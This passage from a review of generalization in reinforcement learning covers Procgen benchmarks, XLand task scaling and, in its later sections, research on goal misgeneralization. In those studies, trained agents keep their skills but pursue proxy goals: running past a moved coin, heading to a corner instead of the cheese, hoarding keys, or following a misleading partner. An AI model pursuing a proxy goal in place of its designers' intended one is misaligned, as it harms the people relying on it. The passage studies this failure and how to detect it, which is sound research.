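where $J^*$ is the best possible return on new levels, $J$ is the return of the average of $M$ copies, and $C$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $M$. The quantity $\kappa$ measures how far a new level can be from the nearest training level. Adding copies shrinks only the second term. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and an original agent that plays its training levels perfectly.

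They then trained ordinary networks to move a simulated arm to a target. In each level, the arm's shoulder was at a different angle around the target. All the copies scored about 1.17 on their training levels.

| Training levels | Copies averaged | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |

Going from four levels to eight helped more than averaging a hundred copies. In a version of the task where the arm's starting pose also varied, the researchers added recordings from more starting poses in the same four levels. This raised the score on new levels from 0.39 to 0.49, but the training score stayed above 1.1, so most of the gap remained.

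In a maze of four rooms, ten copies trained on varied recordings did significantly better on new levels than the original agent. Collecting the recordings took only about 12% more timesteps than training the original.

### Learning from recorded play

Andres and colleagues trained agents to imitate recordings of another agent, taken from weaker and stronger stages of its training. The imitation took place either before or during reinforcement learning. In Ninja and Climber, the variety of the recordings mattered more than how well the recorded agent played. They concluded that experience from a wider range of situations across levels prepares an agent better for new levels than near-perfect play does.

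The way demonstrators play can affect generalization even when the training levels stay the same. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compares ordinary demonstrators in Maze and Heist with "blindfolded" ones, who lack some information about the task and have to search for the solution. Each group gave 20 demonstrations on each of 200 levels. Agents that copied the two groups did about equally well on those levels. On new levels, the agent that copied ordinary demonstrators got slightly worse as training continued, while the agent that copied blindfolded ones kept improving. As in ExpGen, learning to search generalized better than learning to go straight to the solution.

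Another approach is to generate new experience from the recordings. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a network to predict how a game will unfold, then has the agent practice in the predicted game. On levels outside the training set in seven Procgen games, this method beat standard methods for learning from recordings.

### The best recent scores and the remaining gap

One of the largest recent improvements came from a programming mistake. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (*Impoola*, 2025) were removing weights from IMPALA networks when an error deleted most of one layer, and the agent still played well. That layer receives every position in the image separately and holds 84% of the standard network's weights. They replaced this arrangement with global average pooling, which averages each detected feature over the whole image. Their largest network, Impoola, has 35% fewer weights than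 IMPALA and scored 17% higher on new levels. The ttom entry had already used average pooling in the 2020 competition.

Pooling makes the network less sensitive to where an object appears. It helped most in games where the character moves around the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view stays centered on the character, the original network did better, especially early in training.

The highest recent Procgen score with 200 levels appears to come from Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*. They trained a wide Impoola network with PPO for the usual 25 million timesteps, on images of 112 by 112 pixels instead of the standard 64 by 64. It scored 0.674 on new levels and about 0.9 on training levels, a gap of 0.23. These scores are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so they are not directly comparable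 with the averages in the table above. At the standard resolution, a network half as wide scored about 0.57. The higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot. It also made training take about 2.7 times as long.

On the same measure, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports 0.27 for the original PPO agent and 0.39 for its own method. Comparisons between papers are also rough because some projects report a running average of test scores during training, which mixes scores from several versions of the agent. Keshari examined the code behind twelve Procgen projects and found that six do this.

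The best agents now nearly master their 200 training levels, so they would gain little from more practice on those levels. Building in what an agent would have learned from additional levels can substitute for them. For example, an agent can be designed to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, or to look around when it is unsure. More levels still help, however. In the 2020 competition, every finalist scored between 0.14 and 0.32 higher with unlimited levels than with 200.

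## Since 2021: training on millions of generated tasks

An agent trained on unlimited levels of a Procgen game still learns only that game, because a new seed changes the layout but not the rules or the goal. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes this kind of variety, such as moving an object to different places, from broader variety, such as picking up an object in one task and opening a window in another. It calls for training on more tasks and more diverse ones, but warns that broader task sets also make exploration harder.

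### Worlds, games and other players

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground built at DeepMind. An XLand task combines a world, a game and the other players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each player a goal made of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. The other players follow their own policies, and some just stand still or act at random.

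A goal can offer several options, each with several conditions. If $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 when condition $j$ of option $i$ holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward at each timestep is

$$r = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}.$$

The agent earns a point for every timestep in which it meets all the conditions of at least one option. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, or two minutes. The agent receives its own goal in coded form, but it can't see the other players' goals or its own reward.

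A few building blocks can be combined into a very large number of tasks. Worlds of 9 by 9 tiles have more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts, and about 200 conditions can form more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion timesteps on 3.4 million distinct tasks. That is about 65 episodes per task. The tasks were drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds, which could form 2.8 billion pairs, so each agent trained on at most about one pair in 800.

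Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the researchers filtered them. The agent and a player that acted at random each tried a task ten times. The task went into training only if the agent rarely scored high, the agent reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. Without the filter, the agents' 10th-percentile score, which they matched or beat on 90% of test tasks, fell by about 65%. The choice of tasks clearly mattered, but the main experiments did not vary the number of tasks.

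### What carried over to new games

The researchers kept two sets of tasks out of training. One had 1,678 generated pairs of world and game, each played with seven different sets of co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The other had 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

The final agents earned some reward in 95% of the generated test tasks. The researchers traced the failures to tasks that a person couldn't do either, such as making an uncooperative opponent hold an object. The median score was 112% of a reference level based on earlier trained agents. The agents could play hide and seek and capture the flag. When the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, the agents did almost as well as if they had started afresh.

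In one hand-designed task, a chasm separated the agent from its target, and the agent fell in and could not get out. The XLand generator never made inescapable places, so no number of its worlds could have taught the agent to avoid them. CoinRun's generator has the same kind of limitation, because it always puts the coin at the end of the level. The XLand generator also never made an upper floor without a way up, but an agent still reached one by throwing objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then freezing the slab in place and walking up it. Agents failed when a task required several such ramps.

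Extra practice raised the agent's score on a selection of the hand-designed tasks from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum of 900 points per episode. The agent practiced each task for 100 million timesteps, and a new agent with the same practice earned 9%. One of the tasks, which the agent could not do at all before the extra practice, was to lure a follower onto a particular floor.

### Learning a task within a few tries

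In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), also at DeepMind, wanted an agent that could learn a new task without extra training to change its network's weights. Their Adaptive Agent plays a version of XLand with extra rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. A task can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to discover it by experimenting.

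The agent plays each task in trials of 10 to 40 seconds, with one to six consecutive trials per training episode. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory, including the rewards it received. Because the agent earns more if it uses early trials to do better in later ones, training rewards it for learning quickly. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses the term *in-context reinforcement learning* for methods that adapt to a new task entirely in the network's working memory, while the weights stay fixed.

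On 1,000 test tasks with new games and new landscapes, the Adaptive Agent improved with more trials in over 80% of cases. In a hand-designed task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. With one or two trials, the agent tried combinations and sometimes hit a dead end. With eight trials, its score on the last one was close to that of an agent that had trained further on the test tasks.

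For comparison, 100 people practiced on 23 other tasks and then played 30 hand-designed ones. The agent's median score rose with extra trials about as steeply as theirs, or more steeply. The agent failed a few tasks that people could do, including one that required using one object to move another, which is very rare in XLand. People failed some tasks the agent could do, probably because the controls were difficult.

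An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a single running summary, did much worse than networks of the same size that could look back at stored moments. The agent also may not have planned its learning very far ahead. It scored the same in its first trial whether it had one trial or eight, although a player with seven more tries can sometimes do better overall by giving up early reward for information. The researchers thought that the agent's behavior might be the best strategy in XLand, or that their training method might have discouraged giving up early reward.

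### Pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks

Bauer and colleagues then compared two sizes of training pool. On each pool, they trained one network with 23 million parameters in its memory component and another with 75 million, for 25 billion timesteps per agent. The agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially the ones they found hardest, and the larger network gained more from the larger pool. The researchers plotted the scores as curves and did not report the gain as a number.

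The pool sizes are the number of worlds multiplied by the number of games, and they greatly exceed the number of tasks any agent could try. Once a task passed the filter, the agent played it for 30 episodes. If an average episode had 3.5 trials of 25 seconds, the middle of each range, one task took about 20,000 timesteps, and the whole run covered about 1.3 million tasks. Even with the shortest possible episodes, the limit would be 11 million. The last three rows of this table are estimates on that basis:

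| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Possible tasks | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Tasks an agent trained on | about 1.3 million | about 1.3 million |
| Tasks that shared a given game | about 25 | about 2.5 |
| Tasks that shared a given world | about 320 | about 25 |

The agents came nowhere near using up either pool, so the extra billions of combinations alone can't explain the improvement. The larger pool probably helped because the same games and worlds came up less often. The researchers suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to the smaller pool, and its 50,000 recurring games would make that possible. Because worlds and games increased together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also used one training run per setting, and all the agents spent their first 4 billion timesteps partly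 imitating the same earlier agent, which had trained on the smaller pool.

Another experiment kept the number of tasks roughly constant but changed how much they varied. One set of tasks combined 50,000 games with 4,000 different landscapes, and the other combined 50,000 games with 5,000 arrangements of objects in one empty room. In the varied landscapes, performance improved with network size up to the largest tested, 75 million parameters. In the empty room, it began to fall beyond 42 million. The comparison is rough because the two groups of agents imitated different earlier agents and took different tests, but it suggests that large networks need varied tasks as well as many of them.

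### Storing solutions or working them out

An agent with memory can do well on its training tasks by recognizing which task it is in and recalling a stored solution, or by learning a general procedure, such as trying things, noticing what brings reward and repeating it. Zisselman and colleagues' agent probably relied on stored solutions in the mazes whose walls it could not see. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes identifying the current task's hidden rules from experience as crucial to this kind of agent. With a handful of tasks, the agent can do this by choosing among the tasks it knows, but when there are too many to list, it has to work out the rules.

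The claim that more tasks cause a change in kind, from recall to inference, has its best support outside reinforcement learning. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on an artificial task where it had to use new information in its input. As the number of training tasks grew, the network switched sharply from memorizing to generalizing. They attribute the switch to a race between two parts of the network. Suppose that storing solutions to $K$ tasks takes training time $t_{\text{store}}(K)$, which increases with $K$, and learning the general procedure takes a roughly constant time $t_{\text{gen}}$. The switch then occurs near the number of tasks $K^*$ at which

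$$t_{\text{store}}(K^*) = t_{\text{gen}}.$$

Below $K^*$, the network memorizes before it learns the procedure, and after that it presumably has little to gain from learning it. Near $K^*$, the outcome is bimodal, with some networks memorizing and others generalizing.

This explanation doesn't require the network to run out of capacity. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also finds that learning speeds determine when memorization gives way, but it reports a separate, second threshold that probably does depend on capacity. Even a network that can infer which task it faces can store and retrieve only a limited number of tasks. If the second threshold does depend on capacity, a larger network should be able to rely on stored tasks for longer as the training set grows. That would fit the Adaptive Agent results, in which the larger network gained more from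 the larger pool, but two pool sizes are too few to show a threshold.

In reinforcement learning, the measured effect of adding tasks looks gradual. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained planning agents on different numbers of tasks, with 20 runs at each number, and their performance on unfamiliar tasks improved consistently with more training tasks. But these agents plan a route through intermediate goals and don't learn from repeated tries, so they don't directly test the switch from recall to inference.

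Most studies of agents that adapt in memory keep the number of training tasks fixed. *Vintix* (2025) trained one model on 87 tasks and found that it mostly could not handle significantly new ones. It reached 47% of expert performance at unlocking a door and 31% of the demonstrator's performance at opening another kind of door, and it failed at other tasks. *METTA* (2026) shows that the agent's design also matters. On robot-arm benchmarks with 10 and 45 families of training tasks, its memory-based agent beat other methods trained on the same tasks by up to about 40 percentage points on unseen families.

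*ICR-RL* (2025) describes an earlier agent, OmniRL, that trained on a vast set of artificially generated decision problems with random rules and rewards. ICR-RL itself does not train on reinforcement learning tasks. It uses a general-purpose prediction model to estimate the value of each action from the agent's recent experience. Language-model agents can also learn from recent experience, and *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains them on games such as Minesweeper and tests them on others such as Mastermind.

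None of these experiments increased the number of tasks in small steps for an agent with memory, with many runs at each step. Such an experiment could show whether agents shift from memorizing to generalizing suddenly or gradually, because near a true threshold some runs should memorize and others generalize. The CoinRun runs did not split this way, but those agents had no memory and could not adapt during a level.

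### From one training task to ten

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did add tasks in small steps, though at a much smaller scale. They trained teams of cooperating agents from recorded play alone. In RWARE, a simulated warehouse, a task is a particular layout with a particular number of robots. The other environments are SMAX, a combat game; Connector, a grid puzzle; and LBF, in which agents gather food. The researchers increased the number of training tasks from one to between five and ten, and tested the teams on a fixed set of unseen tasks. The table gives the largest improvement over training on a single task, averaged over three training methods.

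| Environment | Most training tasks | Score on unseen tasks, compared with one training task |
|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 8 | 5.4 times as high |
| SMAX | 5 | 3.2 times as high |
| Connector | 10 | 2.9 times as high |
| LBF | 5 | 1.3 times as high |

Scores on unseen tasks generally rose steadily and then leveled off. One method, which estimates the value of actions, instead got worse on LBF as tasks were added. The researchers suspect this was because most LBF recordings showed expert play, which gives such methods little to compare.

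In RWARE, as the number of training tasks grew, the score on unseen tasks rose but the score on the training tasks fell. The generalization gap therefore narrowed partly because agents did worse on the training tasks. The researchers think the tasks were too complex for a network of fixed size to learn all of them well.

More recordings of the same warehouse tasks raised the training score, but scores on unseen tasks leveled off. Both scores improved throughout as networks grew from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters. The researchers attribute the leveling off in their main experiment to networks that were too small for the variety of tasks.

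Their theory suggests another possible reason. Let $d(z_i, z)$ measure how different training task $z_i$ is from a new task $z$, and suppose that the return of any policy changes by at most $L \cdot d$ between two tasks a distance $d$ apart. If the trained policy falls short of the best possible return by at most $\varepsilon$ on every training task, then on the new task

$$\text{regret}(z) \le \varepsilon + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z),$$

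where regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. To see why, take the training task nearest to the new one. The best return on the new task can be at most $L \cdot d$ higher than the best return on that training task. The trained policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ there, and at most another $L \cdot d$ when it moves to the new task.

The number of training tasks does not appear in this bound. An extra task improves the guarantee only if it is closer to the new task than any existing training task, so training on ten similar warehouses may improve it little more than training on one. The researchers estimated closeness from features such as grid size and the number of agents. Closeness increased as the training set grew in every environment, but in Connector it soon leveled off because a few training tasks already resembled the test tasks. The bound also assumes that returns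 change smoothly from task to task, which can fail when a small difference in the rules requires a completely different strategy.

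## Since 2021: agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal

The bound derived by Hidaoui and colleagues improves only when a new training task is closer to the test task than the existing ones. Adding original CoinRun levels never brings the training tasks closer to a test level where the coin has moved. An agent trained on the original levels can learn to run, jump and dodge almost perfectly and still go to the wrong place in that test level.

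### A coin in a different place

The agents that ran past the moved coin were trained by Langosco and colleagues with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps. Hilton and colleagues' agents finished about 97% of new levels after training on 10,000 levels, so a shortage of training levels probably did not cause the failure.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with about 100 million training levels, a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Averaged over ten runs, the agents again typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle of a level and went to the end. Their scores hardly changed when the coin was invisible, so they probably collected coins only by accident. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a thousand times as many levels, but the extra levels did not solve the problem.

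A short calculation shows why they couldn't. Take two equally skilled policies, one that heads for the coin and one that runs right. On every original level, both earn the same reward. Now suppose that in a fraction $q$ of the training levels the coin is somewhere else, and that on those levels the policy that runs right earns $\Delta$ less on average. Over $N$ training levels, the difference in average reward is

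$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[R_{\theta_i}(\pi_{\text{coin}}) - R_{\theta_i}(\pi_{\text{right}})\right] = q\,\Delta.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $N$. If $q$ is zero, training gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin, whether it trains on 100 levels or 100 million. A *distinguishing level* is one where pursuing the proxy goal reduces the agent's reward, and the original CoinRun generator makes none.

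### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues' definition has two parts. The agent must earn low reward in the changed levels, and its behavior there must be easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as a fixed set of reactions. To make the comparison precise, they used a method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that treats a program as either an "agent" with a goal or a "device" with fixed responses. If $\tau$ is a record of what the program did, the two explanations give it the probabilities

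$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$ and the second over possible devices $d$. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the behavior. Goal misgeneralization requires that $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceed $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

The test of this definition used a 20-by-20 grid and four kinds of generated path to a goal square. In this test, a device reacts only to what is in the square ahead of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

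| Behavior | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets its memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified the path to the old place as goal-directed and the random wandering as not goal-directed. This matches the distinction the researchers wanted between pursuing the wrong goal and losing the ability to do anything useful.

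They also suggested that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the change, and a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not after the change. If the levels vary too little, the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions and fails in the new situation. Adding layouts can therefore replace one kind of failure with another. An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels would often die before it reached a moved coin, while an agent trained on 100,000 gets safely to the end without collecting the coin. This is an inference from the two conditions, since neither team reported the moved-coin test at several training-set sizes.

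Shah and colleagues added the requirement that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If the character couldn't jump to a coin on a high platform, missing the coin would be a failure of skill. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if making it do the task well would take little extra training or prompting compared with learning the task from scratch. Their version doesn't assume reinforcement learning, so it can also describe an image classifier that has learned to detect snow instead of wolves.

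### Layouts and the location of the reward

A level's layout and the location of its reward can vary independently. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in a growing share of the levels. Randomizing 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and larger shares improved it further. If these agents also trained on 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. With a coin worth 10 points, a policy that always ran right would have lost at most 0.2 points per episode on average at the 2% share, and this small loss was enough to change what most agents did.

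For comparison, the researchers estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed moved coins less often than such an agent would, so the coin had some effect on them. Shah and colleagues found almost no such effect in their agents.

The extra variety may also have hurt the agents' performance. Adam Shimi, commenting on an early account of the experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), pointed out that the 2% share of random coins cut the rate of running past the coin to about a third, but that agents died or got stuck more often as the share grew. Shimi suspected that a few random coins teach an agent that running right is not enough before it is skilled enough to do anything better, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

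Shah and colleagues widened the range of coin positions instead. When the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of a training level, the agents learned to collect it anywhere in a test level, including the first 80%, where no coin had appeared in training. Later theory and experiments, such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), examine how rare the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one can be before they stop affecting what agents learn.

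The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version of the Procgen game Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner, from 1 to 16 cells wide. Agents trained with larger regions succeeded more often when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

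*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at the agent trained with a region 5 squares wide. The team ran it through 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the agent had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The agent was more likely to go for cheese it could see close by. Predictions based on just three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time.

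This agent seems to have learned a mixture of the two goals. A policy that goes to the corner region and then turns toward any cheese nearby would earn the full reward on every training maze. Testing with the cheese three squares from the corner would detect an agent that heads for the exact corner square, but not one that goes to the area and looks around. Whether a level is a distinguishing level therefore depends on which proxy goal the agent might learn. In CoinRun, the character passes most of the level on its way to the end, so a moved coin often comes into view. In a maze, the agent has to choose a branch before it gets near the cheese. That might explain why a narrow range of positions was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze.

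### Proxies that only nearly match

The proxy matched the intended goal perfectly during training when the coin was always at the end of the level or the cheese always in the corner. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game, Keys and Chests, in which the match was imperfect even during training. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, which made half of the keys useless.

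The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed the reward and lowered their discounted return. Sometimes they spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi suggested instead that the agents had learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Both descriptions fit the behavior, and this kind of ambiguity often arises when describing an agent's goal from a few examples.

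Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a game called Monster Gridworld, where only the episode length changed at test time. The agent moves on a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. A good player collects shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

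The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

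Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, which is 120 million episodes of 25 steps or 30 million episodes of 100 steps. The agents trained on 100-step episodes learned the better goal from a quarter as many episodes because those episodes included the situation that mattered. The agents trained on 25-step episodes also had enough information in principle, since they earned points for eating apples and never for picking up shields. But preferring shields lost them few points in 25 steps, so training only partly corrected the preference.

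Several of these demonstrations took deliberate work. Rohin Shah recalled, in reply to an online question from Kaufmann (*All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*), that the team had to adjust Monster Gridworld quite a bit to get clean results. The team acknowledges in its paper that examples designed to show goal misgeneralization reveal little about how common it is.

Shah and colleagues tested an agent that another DeepMind team had trained to visit colored spheres in a hidden order. During training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and lost points at each sphere, although it could observe its own rewards. It did far worse than a random policy because it was skilled enough to keep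 up with its partner past every obstacle. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a harmless failure by comparison. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that following is not always the right choice.

### What decides the goal when training does not

If several goals earn the same reward on every training level, the reward alone can't determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favor proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal because they depend on simpler features or bring more frequent feedback. Running right is simple, and an agent in Keys and Chests finds keys more easily than it opens chests. The researchers offered these explanations after the fact and left it to later work to determine which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

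An agent's policy and its value estimate, the prediction of future reward that PPO trains alongside the policy, can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end passable. The estimate peaked when the character stood just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent ran on through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The policy had learned to move right, whereas the value estimate had come to depend on the wall. Even an agent with a perfectly accurate value estimate could therefore have a policy that pursues something else.

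### Color and shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so the agents could not rely on its location. They then offered the agents a yellow gem and a red line. Agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those in which they had to cross the red line to reach it. Every rewarded object in training had been both yellow and a line, so training gave no reason to prefer either object, and choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

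In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether agents prefer color to shape. They found that shrinking the game's image to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels made the lines invisible about half of the time and the gems about 20% of the time. They therefore redrew the objects and used a smaller maze, where one training run took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. In this version, most of 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

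When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined both the network's initial weights and the training levels. The researchers attribute the split to the way screens encode color. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. If it relies on the green channel, a red line is hard to see and a yellow gem is not, so it goes to the gem. The choice of channel is arbitrary because both work equally well in training.

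To check this, the researchers retrained agents on black backgrounds and measured each one's preference between a red and a green line. That preference accounted for just over half of the variation in the agents' choices between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$), so the explanation is incomplete. Some agents seem to have learned something about shape. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but was still highly capable. Retraining on the same kind of levels can produce an agent that scores just as well but pursues a different goal, so any claim about what a training set teaches needs support from many runs.

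### Predicting the goal from the training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested which goals agents learn. Its 298 agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Every episode used a new maze, so agents could not rely on memorized layouts. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps and each episode at most 200, so agents saw at least 15,000 mazes per stage. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one object and then another. Some also trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that earned no reward.

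The test mazes contained two objects drawn from 24 combinations of color and shape, including a color and two shapes that never served as a training goal. That makes 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between, say, a blue ring and a red diamond, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, such that

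$$P(\text{agent picks } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If this formula holds, an agent that prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ must also prefer $A$ to $C$. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would choose more often for 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, even between objects they had never had to compare.

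On average, shape influenced these preferences more than color. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. But an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds, so which feature mattered more depended on the particular shape and color. Black, the color of the maze walls, had the least influence. The general tendency to favor shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues' gem experiment seemed to show. The two studies used different networks, images and objects, and the other gem experiments suggest that such details can determine the outcome.

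Agents kept goals from early training. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, in addition to crosses. If the two goals overlapped, the agent learned less from the second stage. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on red crosses. An agent that already heads for red objects earns the reward in the new mazes almost from the start, so training has little to correct. The number of mazes was unlimited, but without a distractor each maze held only one object, so going to the red object always worked.

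Brown and Young then tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their model describes an object by a list $\phi$ of its features and assumes that training an agent on one object raises the value of others in proportion to their similarity. For an agent that starts without preferences, the value of object $\phi'$ relative to the training goal $\phi$ is

$$\frac{\phi'^{\top} M \phi}{\phi^{\top} M \phi},$$

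where the matrix $M$ holds the strength of each feature and the influence of each feature on the others. Fitting the model to all the agents gave a strength of 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. After training on red crosses, the formula puts a blue cross at 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring at 25%. Diamonds have a lower strength than red, which fits the behavior of the agent trained on red diamonds.

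The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents together. This table shows how often it and two simpler versions predicted which object an agent would choose more often:

| Version of the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Uses every training stage, in order | 87.7% |
| Uses every stage but ignores the order | 87.1% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% |

An agent's earlier goals clearly matter, but their order matters little on average. These figures come from the same agents used to fit the model, and they include episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The full model's accuracy drops to 79.0% when scored only on the choice between the two objects. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage still predicted agents with two stages with about half the error of random guessing. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they can't separate the effect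 of its history from that of its random seed, though they argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this. They also used only one type of network and one type of maze.

### Objections to the word "goal"

A skeptic could say that none of these agents has a goal. The CoinRun agent may only have a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles, which people describe as trying to reach the end of the level. Any behavior fits some goal if the goal can be arbitrary, and it usually fits more than one plausible goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could have been heading for a tall wall instead of moving right. Their test with a passable wall was evidence against this, but only for the policy, and it could only compare the alternatives they had thought of.

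Their formal answer is to compare agents with devices, and to say a program has a goal only when a goal explains its behavior better than fixed reactions do. The researchers tested this on paths they had generated, not on a trained network. They say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose. So the conclusion that the CoinRun agent is goal-directed still rests on watching it play. Hilton, who had studied the internals of a CoinRun agent, wrote in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's account that there was "no doubt" that such an agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

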